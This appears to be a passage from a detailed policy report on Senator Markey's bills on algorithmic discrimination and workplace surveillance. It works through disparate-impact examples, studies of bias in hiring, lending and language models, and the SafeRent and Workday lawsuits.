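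### Which algorithms and decisions it covers

The House text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *HR 6356 Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025* (2025), covers software that uses machine learning, or something similarly complex, to make a "consequential" decision, to help a person make one, or to produce or rank information that is integral to one. A program that ranks job applicants would count even if a manager made the final choice. The bill probably would not cover a simple spreadsheet formula, such as one a landlord might use to reject everyone who earned less than three times the rent.

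The consequential decisions concern employment, education, housing, utilities, health care, credit, insurance, policing, the courts, elections and government benefits. They also cover access to any business that serves the public, online or off, and the prices it charges, so a supermarket app that gave each customer different discounts might need an evaluation. The FTC could add other kinds.

The bill divides its duties between the developer, which builds the algorithm, and the deployer, which uses it "for a commercial act". A company can be both. A city police department usually isn't acting commercially, so it would not be a deployer. The company that built the department's software would still have to evaluate it before the sale, but nobody would have to check the results each year.

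### What counts as discrimination

The Act would bar developers and deployers from offering or using an algorithm that discriminates on the basis of a protected characteristic, whether intentionally or through disparate impact. A company could defend a practice that affects groups differently by showing that it is necessary for a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest. The defense would fail if another practice could serve that interest with a smaller difference between groups.

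Plaintiffs would not have to identify which part of the algorithm caused the difference. A court would treat the whole algorithm as one practice unless the company proved that its parts could be separated. This would help plaintiffs because even the developer may not know why a complex model scores one group lower.

The bill would also protect more characteristics than existing law does. The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin. Markey's bill would add, among others, age, income level, source of income, immigration status, veteran status, medical conditions and limited English. A landlord could still check whether an applicant can afford the rent, because "income level" excludes the ability to pay for the specific item or service being offered.

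The ban exempts bias testing, noncommercial and security research, and efforts to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

### What companies would have to do

| Stage | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before release or use | Evaluate every expected use; hire an independent auditor if harm is plausible | Evaluate its own intended use; hire an independent auditor if harm is plausible |
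| Every year | Review the summaries that deployers send | Look for harm; hire an independent auditor if there was any |
| Reports | Send full evaluations and reviews to the FTC within 30 days and publish summaries | Send full evaluations and assessments to the FTC within 30 days and publish summaries |
| Notice | Publish its practices | Publish its practices and give people a short notice |
| Appeal to a human | No duty | Offer one when FTC rules require it |

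A company whose first check of an algorithm found no plausible harm would send the FTC a written explanation instead of hiring an auditor. The FTC would have two years to write rules on what companies must consider in that check, but the bill has no delayed start, so the first evaluations would come before the rules.

An auditor would examine the algorithm's data, its test results and its potential for disparate impact, and recommend alternatives. Nobody who had worked on the algorithm, or who had a financial interest in the company beyond the audit fee, could be the auditor. But auditors would not need a license, and the company would choose and pay its own auditor, so it could look for a lenient one.

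The company would then have to take reasonable steps against any harm the audit found. It would also have to certify that the algorithm was unlikely to cause a disparate impact and that its benefits to the people affected probably outweighed the harms. A company that couldn't honestly certify this couldn't legally use the algorithm. The bill doesn't specify who would receive the certificate.

The bill is less clear about algorithms already in use. It requires an evaluation "prior to" deployment, which suggests that an old algorithm would need one only after a material change. But another clause forbids companies from knowingly using an algorithm for any purpose that an evaluation hasn't covered, so a cautious company would evaluate all its algorithms, including old ones.

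The FTC would eventually publish the full evaluations in a searchable database, without trade secrets or personal data. The first time a deployer used the algorithm on a customer, it would give that customer a notice of at most 500 words. A deployer with no existing relationship with a person could put the notice on its website instead.

Neither notice would tell rejected applicants why the algorithm rejected them. The bill would only require the FTC to study, within 18 months, whether companies could feasibly provide such explanations. Lenders already have to give reasons when they refuse credit.

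Markey's office says the bill would give people a right to appeal an algorithm's decision to a human. The bill itself would give the FTC two years to decide when deployers must offer an appeal, and when people could ask for a human to decide instead of the algorithm. Appeals would have to be free, timely and effective, and the FTC would set training requirements for the reviewers. This could have helped a Massachusetts renter described in the agenda, who appealed with references from two landlords but learned that nobody could override the algorithm's score.

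### An example: a rental-screening tool

Suppose a developer builds a tool that scores rental applicants. The developer decides that harm is plausible and hires an auditor, who tests the tool on 1,000 past tenants, 600 white and 400 Black. Landlords had accepted all of them without a score, so the auditor knows which of them later missed rent. The numbers are invented.

| Version of the tool | White tenants who pass | Black tenants who pass | Ratio of the two rates |
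|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 420 of 600 (70%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.64 |
| Revised | 384 of 600 (64%) | 216 of 400 (54%) | 0.84 |

The last column is the selection-rate ratio, which is the lower pass rate divided by the higher one. For the original tool, the ratio is 45 divided by 70, or 0.64. Under federal hiring guidelines from 1978, a ratio below 0.8, or four-fifths, is generally a sign of disparate impact. Markey's bill sets no threshold, but an auditor would probably see 0.64 as a serious problem.

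The developer argues that the tool serves landlords' legitimate interest in getting their rent. The evidence supports this, since 80 of the 1,000 tenants (8 percent) missed rent, compared with 30 of the 600 who passed (5 percent). The auditor then finds that the tool relies heavily on old credit card debts. A version that uses past rent payments instead still passes 600 people, of whom 30 missed rent, and raises the ratio to 0.84. Because the revised tool serves landlords just as well with a smaller difference, the developer can no longer justify the original.

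The case would be harder if 36 of the tenants who passed the revised tool had missed rent. The alternative has to "serve" the landlords' interest, but the bill doesn't specify whether it must do so equally well, or who must prove that an alternative exists. The housing department's rule on disparate impact requires the person suing to prove this.

The developer sells the revised tool to a large landlord, who raises the pass mark. In the first year, 180 of 300 white applicants pass (60 percent), compared with 84 of 200 Black applicants (42 percent), a ratio of 0.70. The landlord now has to hire an independent auditor, report to the FTC and send the developer a summary. Unless he can show that the higher pass mark is necessary, he will probably have to lower it. He could not lower it for Black applicants alone, because that would be intentional discrimination.

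A small landlord would learn much less from a yearly check. If 7 of 10 white applicants and 5 of 10 Black applicants passed, the ratio would be 0.71, but it would rise to 0.86 if one more Black applicant passed. The developer could get a reliable answer by combining the records of hundreds of landlords. However, the bill requires contracts that forbid a developer to combine different customers' data, which might prevent this unless the bill added an exception for bias testing.

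Landlords seldom know an applicant's race for certain. The bill allows for this by having developers describe what they did without that information. Auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses, which works better for large groups than for individuals.

### Penalties and lawsuits

The FTC could treat a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, for which it can already seek more than $50,000 per violation. Its authority would extend to banks, airlines and nonprofits, which it mostly can't regulate now, and it could hire up to 500 more people to enforce the act. State attorneys general could seek $15,000 per violation or 4 percent of a company's average annual revenue, whichever was greater. For a screening company with revenue of $200 million a year, that would be at least $8 million.

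People could also sue, alone or as a class. A court could award them three times their losses or $15,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus punitive damages and legal costs. They would first have to notify the FTC and their state attorney general, who could join the case. Companies couldn't use their terms of service to force people into private arbitration or stop them from suing as a class.

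The bill doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the landlord in the example could not easily estimate his risk. He rejected 116 Black applicants. If each rejection was a violation, they could win $1.74 million, at $15,000 per violation. But if Black applicants had passed at the same rate as white applicants, 120 would have passed instead of 84, so the disparity accounts for only 36 of the rejections. If only those 36 counted as violations, the total would be $540,000.

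### What existing law already forbids

Federal law bans discrimination in hiring, housing and credit, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment in 1971, and Congress wrote them into employment law in 1991. In 2015 the Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows them too, as NCSHA's *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule* recounts. So a renter can already challenge a biased screening tool in court, as the Massachusetts woman did.

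Markey's bill would mainly add prevention to existing law. People can usually use existing law only after they have been harmed, found out that an algorithm was involved and gathered enough data to show a pattern of bias. The bill would require the company to look for that pattern first. It would also give developers clear duties of their own. Under current law, they can argue that only the landlord or employer made the decision.

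### How federal policy changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to "deprioritize" enforcing laws and rules on disparate impact, according to the FTC's *Disparate Impact Policy Statement*. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rule for organizations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Transportation Department repealed its own rule in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department repealed its rule in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

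The changes also reached the areas where algorithms are most common:

- **Credit.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule in April 2026 that the law on credit discrimination does not allow disparate-impact claims, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the rule in October, as Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports.
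- **Housing.** The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed in January 2026 to drop its rule and leave the matter to the courts. It does not appear to have made this final by early December.
- **Hiring.** The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has closed its disparate-impact investigations, according to CHRO Association's *EEOC Moves to Repeal Longstanding Safe Harbor for Voluntary Affirmative Action Plans*. By October it had also sent the White House its plan to withdraw the 1978 guidelines, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports.

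None of these agencies can repeal a law. Kelly (2026), a housing lawyer, warned landlords in *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* that they must still check their policies for discriminatory effects. Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections. But a renter who has to bring her own case is in a much weaker position than one backed by a federal agency.

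The most awkward change for Markey came at the FTC, which would have to write and enforce the rules under his bill. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it would stop bringing disparate-impact claims, saying that Congress had not authorized it to bring them and that they conflict with a "colorblind Constitution", according to Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* (2026). The FTC approved the policy by 2 votes to 0 and relaxed or otherwise changed some of the duties it had imposed on car dealers in earlier discrimination cases. It also dropped its earlier view that discrimination can be an unfair business practice, Consumer Finance Monitor reports.

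Markey's bill would remove the first reason by giving the FTC the authority, but it could not remove the second. An FTC that believed the law was unconstitutional could delay the rules on appeals, accept careless evaluations and bring no cases. Enforcement would then depend on state attorneys general and private lawsuits, so the right to sue would matter much more than it would with a willing regulator.

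### The objections

The bill has no exemption for small companies, so a landlord with one apartment would be a deployer if he used a screening tool. Assuming an audit costs $10,000, 5,000 landlords who each had to pay for one on the same tool would spend $50 million checking nearly identical software. The FTC could prevent much of this spending by letting small deployers rely on the developer's audit when deciding whether harm is plausible.

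Supporters point to the number of people one algorithm can affect. *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), from Rep. Jayapal's office, quotes Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights as saying that AI can "supercharge bias". A prejudiced landlord harms the people who apply to his own buildings, while a faulty tool can reject the same kind of applicant in every city where the developer sells it. This reach is a good reason to audit developers, but a weaker reason to make every small customer hire an auditor too.

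Some of the bill's terms are vague, so companies would have to guess whether a program "facilitates" a human decision or has a "material effect" on one. Because the list of protected characteristics is long, they would also have to justify some ordinary practices. Life insurers charge older people more, for example, and hospital software treats patients differently according to their medical conditions. Companies could probably defend both practices, but they would have to document their reasons.

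The FTC objects to disparate impact on similar grounds. Retail Consumer Products Law's *FTC Updates August 3 August 14 2026* (2026) reports that the agency sees "no apparent limits" to the idea, because almost any policy affects groups differently. The defense of necessity limits it, and courts have applied a similar defense in employment cases for half a century. Companies may still adjust their results to reach a safe ratio, even if the original difference was justified, because that costs less than a trial.

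**Conflicting definitions of fairness.** A tool can be fair by one reasonable measure and unfair by another. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply for apartments, and 90 of the white applicants and 80 of the Black applicants would pay rent reliably. For each race, a tool rejects one in ten of the reliable applicants and accepts half of the unreliable ones.

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
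|---|---|---|
| Reliable applicants accepted | 81 of 90 | 72 of 80 |
| Unreliable applicants accepted | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 |
| Total accepted | 86 | 82 |
| Share of accepted tenants who miss rent | 6% | 12% |

The tool treats reliable applicants of both races alike, but a Black tenant with a passing score is twice as likely to miss rent. For a passing score to carry the same risk in both groups, the landlord would have to be stricter with Black applicants and turn away more of the reliable ones. When two groups miss rent at different rates, no tool that rejects some reliable applicants and accepts some unreliable ones can satisfy both measures.

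The bill bans an unjustified "differential effect" without specifying how to measure it. Some flexibility makes sense, since a missed cancer diagnosis calls for a different measure than a rejected rental application. But two honest auditors using different measures could reach opposite conclusions about the same tool. The FTC would help companies by specifying which measure to use for each kind of decision.

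People could sue over violations of the bill's paperwork rules as well as over discrimination. If a company sent 10,000 applicants a 510-word notice when the limit is 500, a class action could in theory demand the $15,000 minimum for each of them, or $150 million. A judge would be unlikely to award that much, but the company could settle to avoid the risk. Congress could keep the minimum for discrimination and limit damages for technical mistakes to actual losses.

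The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law worked with Markey on the bill. Its president, Damon Hewitt, argues that most AI tools learn from data that reflects generations of segregation and discrimination, so they can repeat old patterns as if they were normal, according to Rep. Jayapal's office. The Lawyers' Committee (2025) also names independent audits and legal protections for people harmed by AI among the bill's main benefits. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union says "black box" systems decide on loans, jobs and parole, though little is understood about how they do it. These are strong arguments for testing and for some right to sue, but they don't show that the penalties are the right size.

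### The Eliminating BIAS Act

The AI Civil Rights Act would leave a gap where the government uses algorithms. Markey's Eliminating BIAS Act, first introduced in December 2023, would partly fill it at the federal level. It would require a civil rights office, with experts and technologists focused on bias, at every federal agency that uses, buys, funds, regulates or advises on algorithms that could affect people's rights, benefits or economic opportunities. According to Markey's office, many agencies have no civil rights office, and many that do aren't required to hire people who understand algorithms (*Sen. Markey, Rep. Lee Reintroduce Legislation to Mandate Civil Rights Offices*, 2026).

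In the text that the U.S. Congress published, each office would report to the congressional committees that oversee its agency within a year of the law's passage and every two years after that. The reports would cover:

- the state of the technology in the agency's field and its risks of bias
- what the agency has done to reduce harm
- how it has consulted companies, civil rights groups, workers and the people affected
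- any new laws or other measures the office recommends

The head of the Justice Department's civil rights division would also have a year to set up a working group of all the offices. The bill authorizes "such sums as may be necessary" instead of a fixed budget.

The offices would have expertise but little power. The bill doesn't let them block an algorithm, inspect one before an agency buys it or investigate a complaint, although some existing civil rights offices can do so under other laws. An office that found a benefits program wrongly cutting off disabled people would only have to mention it in its next report, perhaps two years later. The agency wouldn't have to publish that report.

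The offices would also answer to agency heads whom the president appoints. The Justice Department, which would run the working group, has already repealed its own disparate-impact rule. But the bill's wording covers the "effect or tendency" to subject people to bias, so an office could not properly limit its report to intentional discrimination. Jina John of the Lawyers' Committee said the administration had encouraged agencies to adopt algorithms quickly "without regard for civil rights". If she is right, agencies would at least have to tell Congress in the reports what, if anything, they had done about the risks.

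## How good is the evidence that algorithms discriminate?

The evidence that algorithms can be biased in tests is strong. There is less evidence on how often they harm people in practice, and little that they treat people worse than human decision-makers do. In the agenda, Senator Markey's office warns that AI models "inevitably inherit" the distortions of the world that produced their data, and cites three studies. One covers real job applications, and the other two, from 2018 and 2024, are laboratory tests of older systems.

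### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and most useful of the three. It covers 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One company, pymetrics, screened all the applications.

Pymetrics has applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. For each job, it trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current workers from random people in its database. Applicants who play like the current workers get a high score. The models recommended 58 percent of applications on average, and an employer was unlikely to consider the rest.

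When pymetrics checked its own results, it pooled all the jobs and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under federal guidelines. Bommasani and colleagues also pooled the jobs and got the same result. The models recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold.

But pooling results across jobs can hide large differences. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. A warehouse model recommends 80 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white ones, while a finance model recommends 40 and 60. Both groups have a 60 percent pass rate overall, but for the finance job the Black applicants' pass rate is 0.67 times the white applicants' rate.

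The researchers therefore checked each job separately, as federal guidelines do, if at least 30 applicants had reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with enough data | 772 | 883 |
| Jobs with a significant disparity | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those jobs | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Extra recommendations if those jobs had treated the group like the most successful one | 11,513 | 29,320 |

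The 11,513 extra recommendations would equal about 7 percent of all applications from Black applicants. With hundreds of jobs to test, some would fail by chance, so the researchers used a stricter statistical test. Without it, 136 jobs would have failed for Black applicants.

Some accounts of the study are inaccurate. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, says 26 percent of Black applicants were affected, but that is the share of applications. About 31 percent of Black applicants applied to at least one of the 82 jobs. *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says federal guidelines define such outcomes as discriminatory. But a low ratio is a reason to investigate, and the employer may be able to justify it.

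The study can't show whether these employers could have done so. The researchers didn't know which applicants would have been good at the job, whom the employers hired, or whether pymetrics could have built a fairer model that worked as well. Only 40 percent of applicants reported their race. The results also come from one company's games and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

The researchers also found that the same people tended to be rejected everywhere. Of those who applied for four jobs, 10 percent got no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3 percent expected if each decision had been independent and made at the average rejection rate. The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large companies, where rejections did look independent. I would not read much into this contrast, because the fictitious applicants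 were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, so some would fail repeatedly even if every employer used a different method.

### Faces, dialects and résumés

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people's sex from photographs. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but was at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. When Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later, Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 21 percent to under 2 percent, and IBM's from 35 percent to 17 percent. The improvement is a good argument for publishing audits, but these studies are weak evidence about how today's software chooses tenants or workers.

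Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and in standard American English and asked for decisions about the writers. In hypothetical trials, the models convicted 69 percent of the writers of African American English and 62 percent of the writers of standard American English. The models also matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Yet when asked directly about Black people, the newer models gave mostly positive answers. Their training had apparently reduced openly racist answers without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

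Bui and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with German dialects in models newer than those in Hofmann's study. All the models they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and the bias was stronger when the prompt explicitly identified someone as a dialect speaker.

Tests of hiring have had more surprising results:

- An and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models favored women but gave Black men lower scores than white men with similar qualifications. The researchers estimated that this would change the chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.
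- Karvonen and Marks (2025) found little bias with simple instructions. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be selective, the models favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The gap in interview rates reached 12 percentage points.

A gap of 12 percentage points can be serious. If 30 percent of white applicants and 42 percent of Black applicants got interviews, the ratio of the white rate to the Black rate would be 0.71. Markey's bill would treat this as a possible disparate impact on white applicants, as it would for Black applicants if the groups were reversed.

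In lending, Bowen and colleagues (2024) asked language models to assess real mortgage applications after changing the applicant's race and credit score. Black applicants needed a credit score about 120 points higher than white applicants to have the same chance of approval. A simple instruction to avoid bias eliminated the gap in approvals. But the researchers stated each applicant's race in the prompt, which a sensible lender would not do.

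These experiments isolate bias well because the applicants are identical except for a name, a race or a way of writing. But the direction and size of the bias depend on the model, the task and the instructions, so the agenda's "inevitably" is too strong. Companies have since replaced most of the models tested, and the results don't show whether the latest ones have the same biases, different ones or none.

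### The SafeRent case

The Massachusetts renter in Markey's agenda is Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher that paid about 69 percent of her rent. In 2021 she applied for an apartment in Malden, near Boston. Shelterforce (2025) reports that she gave notice on her old home because the manager of the new complex had told her that her credit wouldn't be an issue.

In May the management company rejected Louis because of her score from SafeRent, a tenant-screening company. SafeRent's scores run from 200 to 800. She scored 324 and needed at least 443, according to press coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. She appealed with her landlords' references, and an employee turned her down four minutes later, according to Louis and Douglas's *Amended Complaint* (2022). She ended up in a less desirable apartment that cost $200 a month more.

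Louis and Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, sued SafeRent in May 2022. They argued that:

1. SafeRent relied heavily on credit history, including debts that had nothing to do with rent.
2. Black and Hispanic people have lower credit scores on average, so they would get lower SafeRent scores. The National Consumer Law Center (2022), which helped represent the women, cited a median credit score of 725 for white consumers to show the gap.
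3. SafeRent ignored the value of vouchers, although housing authorities in Massachusetts pay on average about 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord.
4. SafeRent could identify good tenants with less harm to these groups, for example by leaving out debts unrelated to rent.

The argument is plausible, but SafeRent kept its formula secret and the women had no published test of the scores, so they had to argue largely from what went into them.

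SafeRent replied that it couldn't be liable because landlords made the final decision, according to Insurance Journal's *Suit Claiming Racial, Income Bias in Rental Algorithm Settled for $2.2 Million* (2024). Douglas's experience partly supports this, because her landlord accepted her after a housing group intervened, but Louis's management company had treated the score as final. The Justice Department supported the women's legal theory in a January 2023 filing, according to its *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)* page. In July 2023 the judge let the housing discrimination claims go ahead but dismissed a consumer protection claim.

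The two sides then settled. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to:

- pay up to $2.275 million, of which $1.175 million was for tenants, administrative costs and awards of up to $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas, and up to $1.1 million was for their lawyers
- stop giving landlords a score, or a recommendation to accept or decline, for voucher holders for five years, unless the National Fair Housing Alliance or another agreed organization has validated the score for them
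- require landlords who use two of its scoring models to certify that an applicant has no voucher before they get a score

SafeRent can still send landlords an applicant's credit history and an ordinary credit score. A landlord could therefore still reject an applicant like Mary Louis because of old debts, but would have to decide without SafeRent's recommendation.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is neither evidence nor an admission that the allegations against SafeRent were true. SafeRent still believes its scores are legal and said it settled because litigation is "time-consuming and expensive", according to ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*.

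SafeRent's score may not count as AI under Markey's bill. The company described it as a "rules-based" tool that weighs factors by how well they predict a tenant's behavior, and it could argue that such a formula is too simple to qualify.

### The Workday case

The most important pending lawsuit is against Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organizations use. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software screened him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

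In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claims to proceed as a group case, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that a federal judge refused to dismiss further claims in June 2026. According to Sunil (2026) in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, these included claims of disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. The plaintiffs now also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

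On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to reject those classes and break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. Employers choose whether to turn the features on, and the three features at issue have different designs and training data. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

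Workday's point about who was scored is strong, because an applicant whom no algorithm assessed can't have been harmed by a biased one. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and nearly 500 that didn't. This argument is weaker, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will report rejections from both kinds of employer. A useful comparison would need the pass rates of all applicants, with and without the features.

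The plaintiffs also have a problem with data. Workday says their expert did not analyze age because the records the company handed over don't include it. The yearly checks in Markey's bill could have the same problem.

### Are algorithms worse than people?

A biased algorithm could still be less biased than a human manager. Stanford HAI's summary says that hiring tools "increase racial bias", but the pymetrics study can't show an increase because it has no data on how people would have judged the same applicants.

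In the experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications, Kline and colleagues (2022) found that companies contacted about 25 percent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23 percent of those with distinctively Black names. By their estimate, about 7 percent of jobs discriminated against Black applicants. This figure is not directly comparable with the 10.6 percent of jobs in the pymetrics study, because Kline and colleagues compared equally qualified applicants, while the pymetrics figure could partly reflect real differences between applicants. Some companies in the experiment probably used algorithms as well.

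Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) compared algorithms with recruiters more directly, using a large company's hiring records. A conventional algorithm, trained to pick people like those who had succeeded before, chose better candidates than the company's recruiters but far fewer Black and Hispanic ones. A second algorithm, which gave extra weight to kinds of applicants the company knew little about, also chose better candidates, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. This suggests that an algorithm's design matters more than whether a person or a program does the screening.

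The evidence on lending is mixed as well. Bartlett and colleagues (2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk. The gaps at online lenders that relied on algorithms were similar to those at other lenders for most ordinary mortgages, but smaller for some government-insured loans.

Markey made a stronger claim when he reintroduced his bill. According to GBH, he told reporters that a 2019 report had found lenders 80 percent more likely to reject Black applicants, partly because of biased mortgage algorithms. He seems to have meant a 2021 investigation by the news site The Markup, which used mortgage data from 2019. Its reporters compared applicants with similar finances but didn't have their credit scores. They also measured lenders' final decisions, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap came from algorithms.

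People and algorithms often make decisions together, which may be worse than either deciding alone. Wilson and colleagues (2025) had 528 people choose between job applicants with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose white and nonwhite applicants about equally often without biased advice, but followed severely biased advice around 90 percent of the time. Markey wants people to have a right to appeal to a human, but this would help them less if the human tends to agree with the software.

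### What an audit before release could find

An auditor who tests an algorithm before release can detect some kinds of bias much better than others.

| Problem | Could an audit before release find it? |
|---|---|
| The model scores identical résumés differently because of the name | Yes, if the auditor uses the same instructions as the employer |
| A rental score relies on debts that say little about paying rent | Yes, with access to the formula and records of past tenants |
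| Far fewer Black than white applicants pass for one particular job | Only partly, because it depends on who applies |
| Managers follow bad recommendations without thinking | Not without a trial involving real users |
| The algorithm is more biased than the people it replaces | Only with good records of their past decisions |

Pymetrics shows the limits of testing models before employers use them. It tried to remove bias from every model beforehand, and outside researchers it paid to inspect seven of them confirmed that the company had constrained those models during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues still found disparities in dozens of jobs, perhaps because applicants differed from the people in the test data.

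Yearly checks could therefore matter more than the audit before release, but only if companies examine each job separately. New York City already requires bias audits of hiring software, and its official guidance seems to tell auditors to combine data from different jobs and employers, according to Bommasani and colleagues. An auditor who did that with pymetrics would have found nothing wrong. Markey could avoid the same mistake by requiring companies to report results for each job and letting them combine several years of data when a job has too few applicants.

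## What could employers no longer do with software that watches and judges workers?

Under Markey's three workplace bills, employers could no longer rely mostly on software to decide whether to hire, discipline or dismiss someone. They could collect data on workers only for a short list of purposes and could never sell it. Large warehouse companies could no longer set hourly speed targets. Employers could still monitor people at work, score them with algorithms and replace them with machines.

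### The driver dismissed by email

The delivery driver in the agenda is Stephen Normandin, who spent almost four years delivering packages in Phoenix for Amazon Flex, which pays contractors to deliver in their own cars. According to Bloomberg's *Fired by Bot at Amazon* (2021), Amazon's software rated drivers mostly on punctuality, from "Fantastic" down to "At Risk". In August 2020, Normandin began to get pre-dawn deliveries to apartment complexes whose gates and offices were still locked. A package locker also failed to open, and his rating fell sharply. On 2 October he got an email ending his work because his standing had "dropped below an acceptable level". The agenda dates this to 2021, the year the article came out.

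Normandin appealed and got a series of replies, two of them identical, under different names. The last, on 28 October, acknowledged that drivers have difficult days but didn't mention the gates or the locker.

Senator Markey's office writes that there was "no human to appeal to". Amazon disputes this and told Bloomberg that it investigates every appeal. The Batch's *When Algorithms Manage Humans* reports Amazon's claim that managers review the drivers whom the software flags and that no algorithm makes the final decision. Former employees said these reviews were hasty and sometimes did not happen. A person may therefore have approved Normandin's dismissal after a quick look, and the No Robot Bosses Act would have to settle cases like this.

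### What does "primarily" mean?

Markey and his allies have described the central ban in the No Robot Bosses Act in four ways. The qualifier is "primarily" in the agenda and "predominantly" in the Senate bill, according to Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace* and EPIC (2026). It is "exclusively" in the House text from the U.S. Congress, and the June press release from Senator Markey's office has no qualifier.

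| Wording | A manager glances at a score and approves a dismissal | A manager investigates and gives the score some weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on software (press release) | Banned | Possibly banned |
| Rely "primarily" or "predominantly" on it (agenda, Senate bill) | Probably banned | Allowed |
| Rely "exclusively" on it (House bill) | Arguably allowed by this clause alone | Allowed |

The Senate bill doesn't define how much human involvement is enough, Biometric Update reports. Suppose software flags 40 drivers for dismissal, and a manager spends an hour on the list and approves 39. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of a careless review, because a careful manager would also approve nearly all of a good list. The average of 90 seconds per driver is more suspicious, but some cases are simple.

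A better test is whether the manager considered any information the software didn't have. In Normandin's case, that would have meant checking his calls to driver support about the locked gates. Without a test like this, a company could put a person at the end of an automated process and say a human made the decision. In the hiring-advice experiment, people followed even severely biased recommendations around 90 percent of the time, which suggests that such a person might change very little.

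The House bill has a weaker ban but a stronger second rule. An employer couldn't use a program's output in a decision unless somebody with relevant experience had independently corroborated it through "meaningful oversight". The worker would get a free explanation and a copy of the data within seven days of the decision, and could then appeal to a different person. The program would also need testing before use and an independent test for discrimination every year.

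A requirement for human review would be hard to apply to hiring. If an employer got 2,000 applications and software rejected 1,900, a five-minute human review of each rejection would take about 158 hours, or four weeks of full-time work. Some employers would spend that time, and others would limit the number of applications or go back to cruder filters, such as requiring a degree.

The Senate bill has several further duties:

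- Employers and developers would evaluate a system before its use, and employers would assess its effects every year.
- Workers would get at least seven days' warning before a dismissal or other adverse decision that uses the software, except after egregious misconduct.
- Applicants could ask for a person to review them, and workers could choose a human manager over an automated one.
- Employers would have to bargain with unions over introducing these systems.

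### What employers could know about their workers

The Stop Spying Bosses Act would require an employer to have one of six main purposes for collecting a worker's data. The House text lists these as essential job functions, the quality of goods and services, periodic performance assessment, legal compliance, health and security, and pay or benefits. The data would have to be strictly necessary, and the employer would have to use the least invasive method and monitor as few people as possible.

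Employers would have to assess performance over at least a full day at a time. A call center therefore couldn't justify scoring its staff every ten minutes as a performance assessment. It might still try to justify the same tracking as quality control, since the bill doesn't specify how the two purposes differ.

Employers couldn't use the software at all for some purposes, such as identifying union supporters or whistleblowers, or finding out workers' immigration status. They also couldn't collect data on off-duty workers, whether at home or in the break room. A company could track a delivery van during a shift but would have to stop tracking the driver's phone when the shift ended.

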